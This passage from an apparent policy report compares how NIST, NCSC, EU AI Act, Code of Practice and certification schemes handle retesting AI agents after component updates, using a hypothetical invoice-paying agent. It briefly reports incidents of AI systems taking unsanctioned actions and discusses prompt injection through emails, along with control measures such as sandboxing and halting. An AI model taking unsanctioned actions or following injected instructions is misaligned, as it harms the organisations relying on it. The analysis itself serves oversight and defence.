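Since 2025, NIST has been preparing AI versions of SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. Each version, called an overlay, selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. The project's page, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases, but it does not yet have an overlay for agents. Its only draft, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, meaning models that make forecasts or classifications. That month, NIST also asked industry how changes to an agent affect its controls.

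Control CM-4 in the general catalogue already requires an organisation to analyse the security impact of a change before making it, and an optional enhancement requires it to verify the affected controls afterwards. An overlay for agents could include guidance on how to do this when another company makes the change without announcing it. Without that guidance, A could comply for its payment server but would have little to analyse when the provider updates the model.

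The UK and its partners have focused on limiting what an agent can do. In May 2026, the NCSC and agencies from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents. According to Biometric Update, it calls for continuous authentication while an agent runs and a central point that decides whether to permit each action.

The NCSC followed this with interim guidance in August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials, only the permissions its task needs and no network access by default. It also recommends keeping tamper-proof logs. According to Professional Security, the NCSC also advises always running agents in a robust sandbox and being able to halt them immediately.

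Most of these measures are enforced controls, which are a sensible priority when nobody can predict how the next version of a model will behave. But the two outlets describe no list of changes that require a new test. The NCSC advises keeping AI security under review because it is evolving rapidly, but A can't tell from that advice whether to repeat E1 after an update or wait until the end of the quarter.

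Under SR 11-7, the long-standing supervisory guidance on model risk, US banks were expected to validate models before use, monitor them and document decisions about changes. Srivastava reports that several US agencies replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote. A bank that used an agent like A's would therefore have to look elsewhere for instructions on revalidating it. The bank's other duties, such as those on security and outsourcing, would still apply.

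The FSB's consultation report of June 2026 covers agents. According to AIUC, it calls for version control, monitoring of providers' updates and reassessment after certain events. AIUC criticizes it for not defining a material change. The report lists suggested practices, so even a precise definition would bind a bank only if its regulator adopted it.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system. A change is substantial if it happens after the system is on the market or in use, the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment don't count as substantial, much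 as under the FDA's change plans.

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system will take on the provider's duties. But the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, probably doesn't cover an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. For many listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

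The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a practical way to allocate legal duties, but a poor guide to whether security evidence still applies, because a small amount of additional training can change how a model treats instructions in emails.

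The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, contains the closest official rule on reusing evidence about a model. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security can forgo independent external evaluation of a systemic risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
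- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference in the new model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the Code's risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison.

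These conditions resemble a non-inferiority test, but they suit the risk of dangerous capabilities better than the risk of prompt injection. If a model scores no higher on benchmarks of dangerous biological knowledge, this is some evidence that it can't give a criminal more help, but a low capability score doesn't show that it will resist prompt injection. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, a protective prompt reduced attack success much more on the larger of two models than on the smaller. The Code also compares models, so even a well-supported finding of similar safety wouldn't cover A's tools, payment rules or mailbox.

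### What the schemes leave uncovered

The table compares the schemes on the same questions. It leaves out the NIST overlay for agents, which has no draft, and the US model-risk guidance, which excludes agents.

| Scheme | What it covers | Versions named | Change that requires a new test | Regular tests | Can the insurer compare A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent, within the scope its vendor chooses | Depends on the scope | Changes the company has listed for approval; the company tests them itself | Outside tests every three months; yearly audit | Only with the test reports, if the methods match |
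| NCSC method, as used for FIOR | A product, here the gateway | One release | Any later release | None reported | No; it doesn't assess agents |
| CREST | The testing company | None | None for the agent | None for the agent | No |
| AI Controls Matrix | A provider's controls | The auditor checks a sample | Significant changes, under the provider's own policy | Yearly audit | Their controls, but not their resistance to attack |
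| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management of AI | None | Whatever the company's procedures require | Yearly visit | No |
| HITRUST's requirement | An AI system | None | New models; new or significantly modified infrastructure | At least yearly | Only with the test reports, if the methods match |
| Joint and NCSC guidance | How organisations deploy agents | None | None reported | General advice to keep security under review | No |
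| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | The assessed system | Substantial modification | None fixed for changes | No; invoice agents are probably outside the rule |
| EU Code of Practice | A general-purpose model | The new and reference models | A model that isn't similarly safe or safer | Depends on the risk | No; it compares models |

None of these schemes requires an independent test of a complete, precisely identified agent whenever one of its components changes. The FIOR assessment is tied to an exact release of a gateway, not of an agent. AIUC-1 covers an agent and provides for frequent outside tests, but an update can run for almost three months before the next test. HITRUST requires a test before a new model goes into use, but that requirement doesn't cover prompts or tools.

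Testing on a fixed schedule is practical because a certifier can plan and price four tests a year. If a rule required an outside test after every change, the cost would depend on how often the model provider, the tool operators and the harness vendor released updates.

The insurer could close part of the gap in its contract with A. It could accept an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence about A's general controls, require a list of component versions with each quarterly report, and use AIUC's longer list of material changes to decide when A must run the tests in its change plan. The insurer could compare the two agents only if B had the same terms and tests.
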